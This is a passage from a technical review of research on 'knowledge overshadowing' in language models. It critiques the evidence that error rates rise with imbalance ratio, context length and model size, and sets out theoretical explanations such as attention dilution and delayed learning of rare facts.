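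Dang and colleagues also found that the disrupted attention can spread to contexts with similar wording, including some outside the original task. This finding, from a different research group, gives some support to the idea that shared text contributes to errors. It does not show that errors increase with L, which compares the length of the shared text with that of the distinguishing part.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) offers a way to control the amount of training. In one experiment, the T5-Small model trains on synthetic biographies under four conditions. The share of facts that appear only once differs between conditions, but each condition has 10,000 samples. Zhang and colleagues' sets, by contrast, grow from 3 samples at 2:1 to 101 at 100:1. They could keep the size constant by filling the smaller sets with unrelated facts, ideally ones the model already knows,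 so that P could rise without more training or more new knowledge.

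## Whether larger models make more or fewer of these errors

According to the log-linear law, R rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. This is surprising because larger models usually answer factual questions better. Zhang and colleagues explain the rise by compression. They argue that a larger model is better at finding patterns that summarize many examples, and that it merges the rare fact into the pattern of the common one. In 2024 they gave a similar explanation, that larger models generalize better and overshadowing is a case of generalizing too far.

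The compression argument has a weak point, because for a language model, compressing text better means predicting it with a lower loss. Giving "Year" a high probability after "Happy Groundhog" raises the loss on that example, so a better compressor of the training data should make this error less often. At high imbalance ratios, the rare example adds so little to the average loss that a model could fail to learn it, but this is equally true of a small model.

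### Five sizes of Pythia

Comparing models within one family avoids many other differences. EleutherAI, a research group, trained its Pythia models on the same text in the same order, varying only their size. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five of them on random tokens in 2024, with these values of R in percent:

| Parameters | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 | 77.3 |
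| 410 million | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 | 78.7 |
| 1 billion | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 | 78.4 |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 78.4 |
| 2.8 billion | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 | 82.1 |

The average rises by 4.8 points from the smallest model to the largest, or about 1.2 points each time the size doubles. For comparison, doubling the imbalance ratio between 10:1 and 25:1 adds about 13.5 points to the average over all nine models. Most of the increase with size comes from a single model, and the average rises by only about one point between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

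The averages combine opposite trends. The largest Pythia model has a higher R than the smallest at 10:1 and 25:1, by 16.8 and 10.9 points, but a lower R at 50:1 and 100:1. The low ratios may be the better test, since R has little room to rise when it is already above 90%. But R does not rise steadily with model size even at 10:1, where the model with 1 billion parameters has the lowest R of the five. The same model has the highest R at 50:1 and 100:1.

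The study reports variation between runs of less than one point, which can't explain differences this large. But it has only one pretrained model of each size, so any peculiarity of that model looks like an effect of size. For instance, all the models used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

### The batch-size problem

The trend looks stronger when we include the other families. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B have average rates of 90.3% and 90.6%, about eight points above the largest Pythia model. However, Zhang and colleagues did not train all the models in the same way. They used a batch size of 16 for Pythia and Phi-2 and a batch size of 1 for GPT-J, Llama-2 and Mistral. (The batch size is the number of examples that a model processes before each update of its parameters.)

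With 16,000 training examples, a batch size of 16 gives 1,000 updates per epoch, or 40,000 over the 40 epochs. A batch size of 1 gives 640,000, so the larger models received 16 times as many updates at the same learning rate.

It is hard to know whether this raised or lowered their R. More updates could help a model learn the exceptions, but Zhang and colleagues found that R increases with weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters during training. Common training software applies it at every update, so the larger models may have had 16 times as much shrinkage.

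Statistical adjustment cannot separate the two explanations, because every model with at least 6 billion parameters had a batch size of 1 and every smaller model had a batch size of 16. Phi-2 and the largest Pythia model have the same batch size and about the same number of parameters, but their average rates are 88.7% and 82.1%. This 6.6-point gap is larger than the difference between the smallest and largest Pythia models. GPT-J has more than twice as many parameters as Phi-2, but its average is almost the same, at 88.8%.

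The natural-language tasks have the same problem and cover fewer models. On the time task at 100:1, R was 26.3% for Pythia-410M, 50.1% for Phi-2, 45.9% for GPT-J, 59.4% for Mistral-7B and 70.5% for Llama-2-7B. R is generally higher for the larger models, but Phi-2 has a higher R than the larger GPT-J, and the two 7-billion-parameter models differ by 11 points. The trend also depends heavily on Pythia-410M, the only model with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

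The same study compares two sizes of Llama-2 on prompts about celebrities. The error rate was 82.7% for the model with 7 billion parameters and 86.1% for the one with 13 billion. When the researchers repeated the less popular condition in the prompt, the larger model had the lower error rate, at 80.8% compared with 83.3% for the smaller one. Because the direction of the difference changed with the wording of the prompt, these results are weak evidence that size consistently raises or lowers the error rate.

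The 2025 size curve does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues based it on ten models, ranging from Pythia-160M to a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, with P and L both set to 5. They used the same model families as before, and their appendix lists the same two batch sizes. They write that they trained each model until it converged, but the appendix gives 40 epochs for all of them. After a fixed number of epochs, some models may be much further along in learning the rare examples than others.

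Their successful predictions for natural-language tasks don't rule out batch size as the cause either, because the random-token and natural-language experiments used the same kinds of models with the same batch sizes. If batch size caused the trend in both, a line fitted to one set of results would still predict the other.

### MemoTrap and inverse scaling

Zhang and colleagues compare their result with MemoTrap, the source of their proverb task. Its creators entered it in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the contest, which drew 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11.

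One MemoTrap prompt asks for a quote ending in "heavy" and then begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "heavy" and to the usual ending, "fonder". In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as the models got larger, from above the 50% expected by chance to below it. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. A small model may also do well for an uninteresting reason, such as tending to repeat words from the prompt, which include "heavy".

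In this contest, "larger" models were those trained with more compute, because they had more parameters, more training text or both. More training text probably included more copies of the proverb ending in "fonder". The MemoTrap trend therefore mixes the effects of size and repetition, whereas the fine-tuning experiments used the same examples for every model. MemoTrap also doesn't test recall of a rare fact. Zhang and colleagues point out that in their experiments, the training data includes the uncommon sequence.

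Another prize-winning task, NeQA, is similar to their negation task. It adds "not" to multiple-choice questions, for example, asking what a beagle is not a type of. Small models answered almost at random, while many larger ones did worse than chance, choosing answers such as "dog". McKenzie and colleagues think that the small models couldn't handle the format, and that the larger ones could but ignored the negation. In that case, the larger models do worse because they have learned only part of the task.

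This explanation suggests that models may improve again once they can do the whole task. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested this prediction on Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters. Accuracy on six of the eleven tasks, including MemoTrap, fell and then rose as the models got larger. The recovery on MemoTrap was slight, and the largest model still scored below chance.

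Wei and colleagues then put one solved example in the prompt, but the model with 540 billion parameters still did not clearly outperform the one with 1 billion on MemoTrap. An example with written-out reasoning helped all the models with at least 8 billion parameters, though the largest did slightly worse than the next largest. So how a model uses the prompt seems to matter as much as its size.

These results are a poor guide to current models. GPT-4, the newest model tested, came out in March 2023, and McKenzie and colleagues did not know its size or how OpenAI had trained it. Many current models write out their reasoning before answering and have had much more training in following instructions. Reasoning helped PaLM, but instruction training might not help. On another task from the contest, which asked models to repeat a sentence without correcting its mistakes, performance declined more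 steeply with size in some model families with this training.

Newer work still reports inverse scaling, though not for competing facts. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), illustrates it with tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 problems from standard benchmarks on which larger models do worse. Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters answered 48–68% of them correctly, while those with 70 to 405 billion answered 41–54%. But the problems make up at most 11.3% of any one benchmark, and they were selected because large models fail on them, which exaggerates the difference. They test reading and reasoning, among other things, so they don't show how often a common fact replaces a rare one.

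### Recall of scholarly references

Evidence from pretrained models suggests the opposite. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. SourceVerify, an automated service, checked whether each reference was real and its details correct, and another language model judged its relevance. The researchers combined these judgments into a quality score from 0 to 1.

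For 16 models with known sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1. With S for the number of parameters in billions and T for the number of works on a topic, it is:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10}S + 0.46\log_{10}T - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

For a topic with 10,000 works, the curve predicts a score of 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters, 0.35 with 70 billion and 0.62 with 405 billion. A tenfold increase in model size raises the predicted score as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works.

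Size and topic frequency together account for 60% of the variation in scores, so other differences between models also affect them. For example, the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 have average scores of 0.61 and 0.45.

Larger models also recalled papers that were more obscure. The papers recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Very rare topics remained difficult even for large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout.

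Some errors by the smallest models resemble overshadowing. Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) gave nine references on political science, and eight were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 (8 billion) named an author called Smith on all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues think that such models fill the gaps with common names. These errors show that small models can also produce common answers where rare ones belong, but they don't prove overshadowing, since the models may never have stored the papers they needed.

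The researchers explain the benefit of size in terms of interference between stored facts. They assume that a model represents more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap and recalling one brings up traces of others. A larger model has more directions, so its facts overlap less and it can recall those with weaker traces. On this account, greater size should reduce interference, but Zhang and colleagues claim the opposite.

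However, the argument treats the directions as nearly random. Two facts worded almost identically may have similar representations in a model of any size, so extra room may not separate them. The study did not examine pairs of similar facts, and its score would not show whether a wrong reference came from a particular competitor.

The study is also correlational, since newer and larger models differ in their training text as well as their size. The number of works on a topic is only a rough measure of how often the topic appeared in that text. The first author is a co-founder of SourceVerify, but the other four authors checked the service against human ratings and found 94.4% agreement. All of its mistakes were failures to confirm real papers, so it did not inflate the scores by counting fabricated papers as real.

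### How both results could be true

A larger model could recall more rare facts and still replace more of them with common ones. Suppose two models answer 100 rare prompts with these invented results:

| Outcome | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rare answer | 20 | 60 |
| Dominant answer | 10 | 25 |
| Another wrong answer | 70 | 15 |
| Recall on dominant prompts | 50% | 100% |
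| R | 20% | 25% |

The larger model makes half as many errors, but R is higher because a larger share of its errors are the dominant answer. The smaller model has often learned neither fact and gives an unrelated answer. The larger model has learned the common fact thoroughly and gives it when it fails to recall the rare one.

This cannot explain the highest rates in the fine-tuning experiments, because a model that gives the dominant answer to nearly all rare prompts can give few correct ones. But those experiments may not have been a good test of the effect of extra capacity. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, which gives Pythia-160M room for 320 million bits. The 19.6 million random tokens would contain only about 306 million bits even if none repeated, because choosing one token from Pythia's vocabulary of roughly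 50,000 takes 15.6 bits. Most of the shared text does repeat, so even the smallest model might have had enough room for every example if it started from random parameters. Large models trained on trillions of tokens have much more to store, which could explain why size helps there.

The easiest useful check would be to fine-tune the largest Pythia model again with a batch size of 1 and change nothing else. If its R rose to about 90%, the batch size could account for most of the model's difference from Llama-2 and Mistral.

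To test the effect of size alone, researchers should train several sizes of model from one family on the same examples, in the same order and for the same number of updates, with a learning rate suited to each size. They should repeat this with different random strings and compare the models at the point where they recall the dominant facts equally well, since larger models may learn faster. They should also count correct, dominant and other answers separately. If the dominant answer became more common with size while the correct one became rarer, Zhang and colleagues would be right that larger models overshadow more. If both became more common, the larger models would be replacing unrelated guesses with facts they had learned, sometimes for the wrong prompt.

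## Theoretical explanations of the two effects

The log-linear law describes how error rates change but does not explain why. A good explanation should account for the size of the increase as well as its direction, and the simplest candidate does not account for the size.

Suppose that a model ignores the distinguishing token with probability q and otherwise answers correctly. When it ignores the token, it has only the shared context to go on, so it gives each answer in proportion to its frequency in training. The two rates are then

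$$\mathrm{HR} = \frac{qP}{P+1}, \qquad \mathrm{RR} = 1 - \frac{q}{P+1}$$

On the time task, Llama-2-7B had an R of 45.7% at 10:1, which requires a q of about 0.48. None of the papers makes this calculation. With the same q, R would be about 48% at 100:1, but the observed rate was 70.5%. Raising P from 10 to 100 increases the dominant answer's share of the data only from 91% to 99%, so matching the frequencies adds about two points to R. To reproduce the observed rates, q has to rise from 0.48 at 10:1 to 0.51 at 25:1, 0.59 at 50:1 and 0.71 at 100:1.

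Under greedy decoding, a model that ignores the token always gives the dominant answer, so P drops out of the equations. HR and R then both equal q, and RR equals 1. Either way, imbalance must change how often the model ignores the token, and a theory has to explain why.

### The generalization bound

Zhang and colleagues attribute the effects of both P and L to over-generalization. In their view, more dominant examples and longer shared contexts help a model generalize the dominant pattern, which it then applies to rare prompts as well. They support this with a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on a model's expected loss on new examples from the same source as its training data. In slightly simplified notation, it reads

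$$E \lesssim \widehat{E} + 2\mu C + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here E is the expected loss on dominant facts, including ones absent from training, and Ê is the average loss on the m dominant training examples. The symbol ≲ means the inequality holds up to a constant factor.

C is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available models could fit random labels on the same examples. If the models could fit any labels, C is high, and a low training loss is weak evidence about the loss on new examples.

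The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. When δ = 0.05 (at least 95% probability), the term is 0.39 with 10 dominant examples and 0.12 with 100.

The factor μ limits how much the loss can change when the model's scores for the tokens change. If h⁻¹ in the paper means 1/h, it is

$$\mu = \sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{V-1}{h(L)}\right)^2}\,\bigl(1 - p_{\min}\bigr)$$

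where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p_min is the lowest probability the model gives to the correct answer on any dominant example. Zhang and colleagues do not specify h(L), except that it increases with L. A longer shared context therefore lowers μ. They also hold the number of rare examples fixed, so a higher P means a higher m and a smaller last term. Both changes tighten the bound, and both raise R in the experiments.

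The bound limits the loss on dominant facts, but the errors occur on rare prompts. A model that has learned to continue "Happy New" with "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" with "Day" has a low loss on both, so good performance on the dominant fact doesn't imply confusion about the rare one. Even when the bound decreases, the actual loss on dominant facts may not.

The bound also omits the number of rare examples. With 1,000 dominant examples, the bound is the same whether the training set has one rare example or ten, so it cannot explain an effect of the ratio. It does not imply a straight line in the logarithm of P or L either, because the sample-size term falls with the square root of m and h could be almost any increasing function.

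Zhang and colleagues treat C as a constant, but larger models can usually fit more random labels, which would raise C and loosen the bound. By their reasoning, larger models should then generalize the dominant pattern less and make fewer of these errors, but under the log-linear law, larger models make more.

The bound is probably too loose to predict error rates. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an h(L) of 10, the square root in μ is about 5,000. Even if the model gives every dominant answer a probability of at least 99%, μ is still about 50.

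### Where the length term comes from

Zhang and colleagues obtain h(L) by comparing the average loss per token of a text that ends in a wrong answer before and after adding one token of context. A context token is easier to predict than a wrong answer, so adding one lowers the average. But the average can fall without any change in the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer. For example, if the wrong answer has a loss of 10 and each context token has a loss of 0, the average is 1 over ten tokens and 0.1 over a hundred.

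The derivation also assumes that, late in training, the model's probabilities approach the frequencies in the data. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption mild and make it because the real training dynamics are intractable. The wrong answer never follows the rare prompt in the data, so under this assumption its probability must approach zero. The assumption therefore rules out the overshadowing errors that the theory is supposed to explain.

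The bound is therefore compatible with the two effects but does not predict them. The broader idea of over-generalization could still be right, and some experiments support it.

### Gradient agreement and weight decay

The 2024 study measured generalization with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio. A gradient gives the direction in which a training example pushes each parameter, and the ratio is high when different examples push a parameter the same way. Earlier research had linked this agreement to better generalization. Zhang and colleagues found that R and the signal-to-noise ratio both rose as they increased P and L.

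For P, some of this correlation is automatic. Suppose that every dominant example pushes a parameter by +1 and every rare example pushes it by −1. Under a standard definition, the squared mean divided by the variance, the ratio is then (P − 1)²/(4P). It rises from about 2 at 10:1 to 24.5 at 100:1 because a larger share of the examples have the same answer, even before the model has learned anything. A more informative comparison would keep P and L fixed and test whether training runs with more gradient agreement also have a higher R.

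The weight-decay experiment comes closer to this because it changed a training setting rather than the data. Increasing weight decay, which often improves generalization, raised both gradient agreement and R.

This fits over-generalization, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Storing an exception requires parameters that respond to one rare token, and weight decay shrinks those parameters towards zero. With few examples to restore them, the model may lose the exception even if it has not learned the dominant pattern any better. The researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing whether stronger weight decay makes the model answer more new dominant prompts correctly.

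Weight decay is unlikely to explain much of the error rate at the researchers' standard settings, a decay of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00001. AdamW, a common training algorithm, shrinks each parameter at every update by a fraction equal to the product of these two numbers. This would shrink the parameters by a total of 0.4% over the smaller models' 40,000 updates and about 6% over the larger models' 640,000 updates.

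### The parallel with memorization

Zhang and colleagues note that their law resembles one for memorization, where a model reproduces passages from its training text. They cite Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2022), who found that memorization rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of three quantities: how often a passage appears, how long it is and how large the model is. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hallucination may be a by-product of the generalization that follows memorization.

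The resemblance is easiest to understand for frequency. A model trained on more repetitions of "Happy New Year" memorizes the phrase better, and may then be more likely to produce it from a partial match such as "Happy Groundhog". The quantities differ even here, because P does not always count repetitions of one passage.

A longer excerpt from a book makes it easier to identify the book and continue it correctly, but a longer shared context matches the dominant and the rare fact equally well, so it doesn't help identify which one the prompt is about. If longer contexts and larger models improve memorization, they should also help the model memorize the rare example, which has a long context too. To explain the increase in errors by better memorization, the theory needs a reason why longer contexts and larger models would strengthen the dominant memory more than the rare one.

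Asking the model about unseen events would distinguish memorization from generalization, since memorizing the Dubai examples alone should not make it more likely to answer "Dubai" for those events.

### Why models learn the rare fact later

Theories of how models learn from unequal data can explain the effect of imbalance without the bound. *PretrainRL* starts from the fact that the training loss weights each fact by its frequency. For a common fact with frequency ξ₁ and a rare one with frequency ξ₂, training tries to maximize

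$$\xi_1 \log p(\text{common answer}) + \xi_2 \log p(\text{rare answer})$$

where each probability is conditional on that fact's own prompt. The sum is highest when both probabilities are 1, whatever the weights, so the weights matter only if the model runs out of capacity or training stops too early.

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (October 2026) lists capacity among the current theories of hallucination. It cites 2025 work that analyzes models as compressors and explains why one with limited capacity would favor frequent knowledge over rare facts. This explanation fits the random-token experiments less well, because even the smallest model may have had room for every example. Capacity also determines which facts a model loses, but not which wrong answer it gives instead.

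Early stopping seems more relevant to those experiments. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) analyzes training in terms of associations between an answer and a subsequence, meaning any selection of the prompt's tokens in their original order. For a simplified form of attention, it shows that the training signal for an association is at most proportional to the product of how often the subsequence appears and how far the model's predictions after it are from the data. So a model can be badly wrong about a rare subsequence and still receive only a weak signal to correct it.

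In the overshadowing experiments, though, the rare example appears equally often at every ratio, while the number of opposing dominant examples changes.

A toy model with two numbers illustrates this competition. The first, u, is how strongly "Happy" favors "Year" over "Day", and the second, w, is how strongly "Groundhog" favors "Day" over "Year". The log-odds of "Year" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "Day") are u after "Happy New" and u − w after "Happy Groundhog". Both numbers start at zero, and the model trains by plain gradient descent on P copies of "Happy New Year" and one copy of "Happy Groundhog Day".

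At first, the dominant examples quickly push u up to about ln P. There the P small pushes from examples that the model already gets right balance the one large push from the example it gets wrong. During this phase the model becomes worse at the rare greeting than it was before training. Then w slowly grows, and the model starts to answer "Day" when w overtakes u. With η for the learning rate, this takes approximately

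$$\text{epochs until correct} \approx \frac{\ln P + 2}{\eta}$$

A numerical solution gives about 4/η epochs at 10:1 and 6.5/η at 100:1. If training stops after 5/η epochs, the model is right about the rare greeting at 10:1 and wrong at 100:1, although the rare example appeared equally often in both cases.

In the toy model, the required number of epochs depends on both the ratio and the number of examples. With n rare examples and nP dominant ones, every push is n times as large, so the required number of epochs is divided by n. A set with 1,000 dominant and 10 rare examples would need a tenth as many epochs as a set with 100 dominant and 1 rare. Raising the ratio from 10:1 to 100:1 with one rare example increases the requirement by only about 60%. If real models behave similarly, adding rare examples should help much more than their effect on P suggests.

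The rare fact stays weaker than the dominant one even after the model has learned it. Late in training, at an imbalance ratio of P:1, the probability of the wrong answer is about 2P/3 times as high after the rare prompt as after the dominant one, or 67 times at 100:1. The correct answer to the rare prompt could be the first to change back to the wrong one when further training or a change in wording disturbs the model.

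### A possible source of the logarithm

The term ln P in the toy model is the advantage that the dominant answer has before the model considers the distinguishing token. Sun and colleagues have a similar term in a formula for the probability of an answer:

$$\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum(\text{associations}) + \log p(\text{answer})$$

Each association measures how much more likely the answer becomes when the prompt contains a particular subsequence, and the last term is the answer's overall frequency. Sun and colleagues compare a wrong answer with a right one and assume for simplicity that both are about equally frequent, so the last terms cancel. In an overshadowing dataset these terms differ by ln P, so the model gets a rare prompt right only if the distinguishing token favors the rare answer by more than ln P.

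This could produce something like the log-linear law if the strength of that evidence varies between facts. As ln P rises, the evidence for more facts falls short of it. If the strengths are evenly spread, the error rate rises linearly with ln P. If most strengths cluster around a middle value, the error rate follows an S-shaped curve that flattens towards 0% and 100%.

An S-shaped logistic curve fits the random-token results fairly well. Drawn through the nine models' average R at 10:1 and 100:1, it predicts 84% at 25:1 and 92% at 50:1, while the actual averages are 82% and 93%. Unlike the straight line, it cannot exceed 100%. It does worse on Llama-2-7B's time task, where it predicts 56% and 64% but the observed values are 50% and 59%. The curve might describe the random-token data better than the straight line does, but four points are too few to establish its shape, and the shape alone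 would not prove this explanation.

The formula of Sun and colleagues depends on the subsequences being independent, which they rarely are in real text. This suggests that length could cause errors through double counting. Suppose both answers are equally common overall, but the dominant answer is five times as frequent within one shared context. Each word of that context then shifts the log-odds toward the dominant answer by ln 5, or about 1.6. Six such words that always occur together are one piece of evidence, but a model that added them up separately would shift the log-odds by 9.7 instead of 1.6. A longer shared context would make the overcount larger.

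Sun and colleagues argue that transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can represent subsequences almost independently. That makes this kind of addition possible but doesn't show that trained models do it. Their experiments suggest that a few tokens can be enough to trigger an error. They kept a quarter of the tokens from prompts that had produced a false statement and replaced the rest, using random tokens in one test. The same false output still appeared more than 20% of the time in models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

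*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studies a similar case, in which the shared token is a surname. Its experiments vary how reliably certain surnames predict personal attributes. As the pattern becomes more reliable, models make more errors that follow it. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests a link with benign overfitting, where a model fits every training example exactly but still makes good predictions on new data. Such a model could reproduce every exception in its training set and still predict a new person's attributes from their surname.

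### How length dilutes one token

Transformers combine information from different tokens through attention. For each position, an attention head gives every visible token a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. If all the scores are equal, one distinguishing token among ten gets a tenth of the weight, and one among a hundred gets a hundredth.

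Hahn turned this intuition into a theorem, which Chiang and Cholak (2022) explain in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. Changing a single input token changes a transformer's output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, where n is the length of the input. When the correct answer depends on one token, a transformer can still be right every time, but on long inputs its probabilities for the right and wrong answers must both be close to 50%.

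Chiang and Cholak illustrate this with a transformer they built by hand to detect whether a string of zeros and ones starts with a one. If the first token's score is 3 higher than each of the other tokens' scores, it gets 69% of the attention among 10 tokens, 17% among 100 and 2% among 1,000. By their formula, the probability of the correct answer at these lengths falls from 59% to 52% and then to 50.2%.

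That is harmless when nothing else favors the wrong answer. But in an overshadowing prompt, the shared context favors the dominant answer by about ln P, or 2.3 at 10:1. In the example with 100 tokens, the first token shifts the log-odds by only 0.08, far too little to overcome that. On this account, length reduces the evidence from the distinguishing token and imbalance raises the amount needed, so the effect of each should depend on the other.

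The theorem assumes that small changes inside the network cause only proportionally small changes in its output. Real models can violate this assumption because layer normalization, a standard component that rescales a network's internal values, can amplify tiny differences. Chiang and Cholak prove that a transformer with an idealized version of layer normalization can be as confident as we like at any input length. Actual software adds a small constant to layer normalization for numerical stability. With this constant, their hand-built transformers still became less confident on longer strings, but much less so than without normalization.

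A model can also give the important token a higher score. To receive half of the attention among n tokens, that token needs a score advantage of ln(n − 1) over the others, which is 2.2 for 10 tokens and 4.6 for 100. This advantage grows slowly with length, and a model can learn to produce it in training. Chiang and Cholak found that transformers trained on short strings had difficulty with longer ones, and that multiplying the scores by log n fixed this. In the overshadowing experiments, the training and test prompts have the same length, so the model has a chance to learn suitable scores.

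Hahn also proved a stronger result for hard attention, where each head attends only to the token with the highest score. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) shows that choosing a small fraction of the input tokens can make such a transformer's output depend on at most a fixed number of the others, however long the input is. The same paper shows that hard attention can easily detect a single zero in a string of ones, because one head can attend to the zero wherever it appears. Detecting "Groundhog" is more like this easy task, although the first result resembles a shared context dominating the model's attention. Transformers can therefore, in principle, solve overshadowing prompts, but they may still take longer to learn how when the context is long.

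### Learning where to look

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo et al., 2025) studies how long a model takes to learn to attend to the relevant input. In its task, a model receives T random vectors and must predict a value that depends only on the last one. A simplified attention layer starts by giving every position equal weight. The layer can't learn how to use the relevant vector until it gets some signal from it, and training does little to increase that vector's weight until the layer can use it. The loss therefore hardly moves for a long time and then drops suddenly.

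The length of this plateau is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,T}{2}\,\ln\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,T\right)$$

where d is the number of dimensions of each vector and ε sets how far the loss must fall before the plateau counts as over. Making the sequence ten times longer makes the plateau a little more than ten times longer. Zucchet and colleagues also trained a small two-layer transformer on a more realistic version of the task. Its plateau grew with T to the power of 0.8, or about 6.3 times for a tenfold increase in length.

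Repeating the relevant vector B times in a sequence shortened the plateau. In both the simplified layer and the small transformer, the plateau depended on T divided by B, a ratio of the same form as L. This gives a theoretical reason to measure relative length instead of the number of shared tokens. The match between the two ratios is imperfect because B is the number of copies of one token, while a distinguishing phrase usually contains different tokens.

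If overshadowing works the same way, a model that trains for a fixed number of epochs could still be on the plateau when L is high. It would answer from the shared context because it has not yet learned to attend to the distinguishing token. But the theory does not predict a straight line in log L, since the plateau grows much faster than the logarithm of the length.

More surprisingly, imbalance shortened the plateau in this research. Zucchet and colleagues made one special vector appear at the relevant position in a fraction of the sequences, as a common fact would. The plateau was shorter even when they tested the model on sequences without that vector. With 64 dimensions and the special vector in half of the sequences, their formula gives a plateau about a quarter as long. The model learned from the common case which position was relevant, and this then helped it with the other cases.

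The difference from overshadowing probably comes from the other tokens, which are random noise in this task, so the model can only improve by attending to the right position. In an overshadowing dataset, the shared context already predicts the dominant answer, so a model gains little by attending to the remaining tokens. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar shortcut in a task where a model had to find the value paired with a given token earlier in the sequence. When they repeated the pairs too often, choosing the most frequent value became a workable strategy, and the model did worse on sequences without repetition.

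Researchers can test these accounts of learning with existing methods. If models ignore the distinguishing token because they have not finished learning to use it, R should fall with further training, and it should fall later for higher values of P and L. Huang and colleagues already measure R after every epoch in their random-token experiments. Extending such runs well beyond the usual stopping point, without weight decay, would show whether the errors eventually disappear. If R stayed high even after the model had fitted every rare training example, delayed learning could not explain the errors.

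## Whether imbalance and length interact

If attention dilutes the distinguishing token in a long prompt, the effect of imbalance should depend on length. Suppose the token would shift the log-odds towards the right answer by 30 if it got all the attention, but attention is spread equally over L tokens. The shift is then 6 at L = 5, 3 at L = 10 and 0.6 at L = 50. The shared context favors the dominant answer by ln P, which is 2.3 at a ratio of 10:1 and 4.6 at 100:1. Of these three lengths, raising the ratio from 10:1 to 100:1 therefore causes an error only at L = 10. The model is right at both ratios when L = 5 and wrong at both when L = 50.

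This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one cause depends on the level of the other. Without an interaction, one curve for P and another for L would be enough to predict the error rate for any combination of the two.

### Percentages and log-odds

Whether two causes interact can depend on how we express the error rate. These are invented values of HR, the rate of the dominant answer on rare prompts:

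| | L = 5 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| P = 10 | 20% | 80% |
| P = 100 | 50% | 94% |

Imbalance and context length interact when their effects are measured in percentage points, but not in log-odds. The higher imbalance ratio raises the rate of the dominant answer by 30 points at L = 5 but only 14 at L = 50. It raises the odds of that answer (its rate divided by the rate of all other answers) from 1/4 to 1 at L = 5 and from 4 to about 16 at L = 50. Both increases are about fourfold, so each adds about 1.39 to the log-odds.

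Both descriptions are correct. Percentages show how many errors users will meet. But an error rate of 80% can rise by only 20 points, so an equally strong effect adds fewer points there than at 20%. Log-odds have no upper limit, which makes them better for testing whether length changes how strong the effect of imbalance is.

The distortion can also make the causes seem to reinforce each other. If the lowest error rate were 5% and each cause multiplied the odds of an error by 4, either cause alone would raise the rate to 17% and both together to 46%. Imbalance would then add 12 percentage points in the short context and 28 in the long one. Some interactions, however, would appear on any scale, such as if a higher P increased errors at L = 5 and reduced them at L = 50.

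R is awkward to convert to log-odds because it is a ratio of two rates and can exceed 100%. This happens when a model gives the dominant answer more often on rare prompts than on dominant ones. Log-odds are infinite at 100% and undefined above it, so an analysis in log-odds should use HR and report recall separately.

### What the experiments varied

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues introduced their random-token experiments as a study of how ratio and length "will interact with the hallucination rate". They varied the ratio at a fixed length and varied the length in a separate experiment. Their 2025 preprint has the same design, with the ratio held at 5:1 while the length varies. Its six ratios and seven lengths make 42 possible combinations, and its two curves, one for ratio and one for length, cover 12 of them.

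Very different joint effects would fit the same two curves exactly. Suppose that R is 20% when P and L are both 5, and that each doubling of one adds 5 percentage points while the other stays at 5. Raising either one alone to 100 then gives about 42%. Raising both gives 63% if the added points sum, 67% if the effects add in log-odds, and 87% if they multiply, so that L = 100 roughly doubles R at every ratio.

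Huang and colleagues also did not test whether imbalance and length interact. In their random-token experiments, every prompt had four shared tokens and one distinguishing token, so L was always 5. They tested imbalance ratios of 5, 25 and 100, four model sizes and three dataset sizes, again changing one factor at a time.

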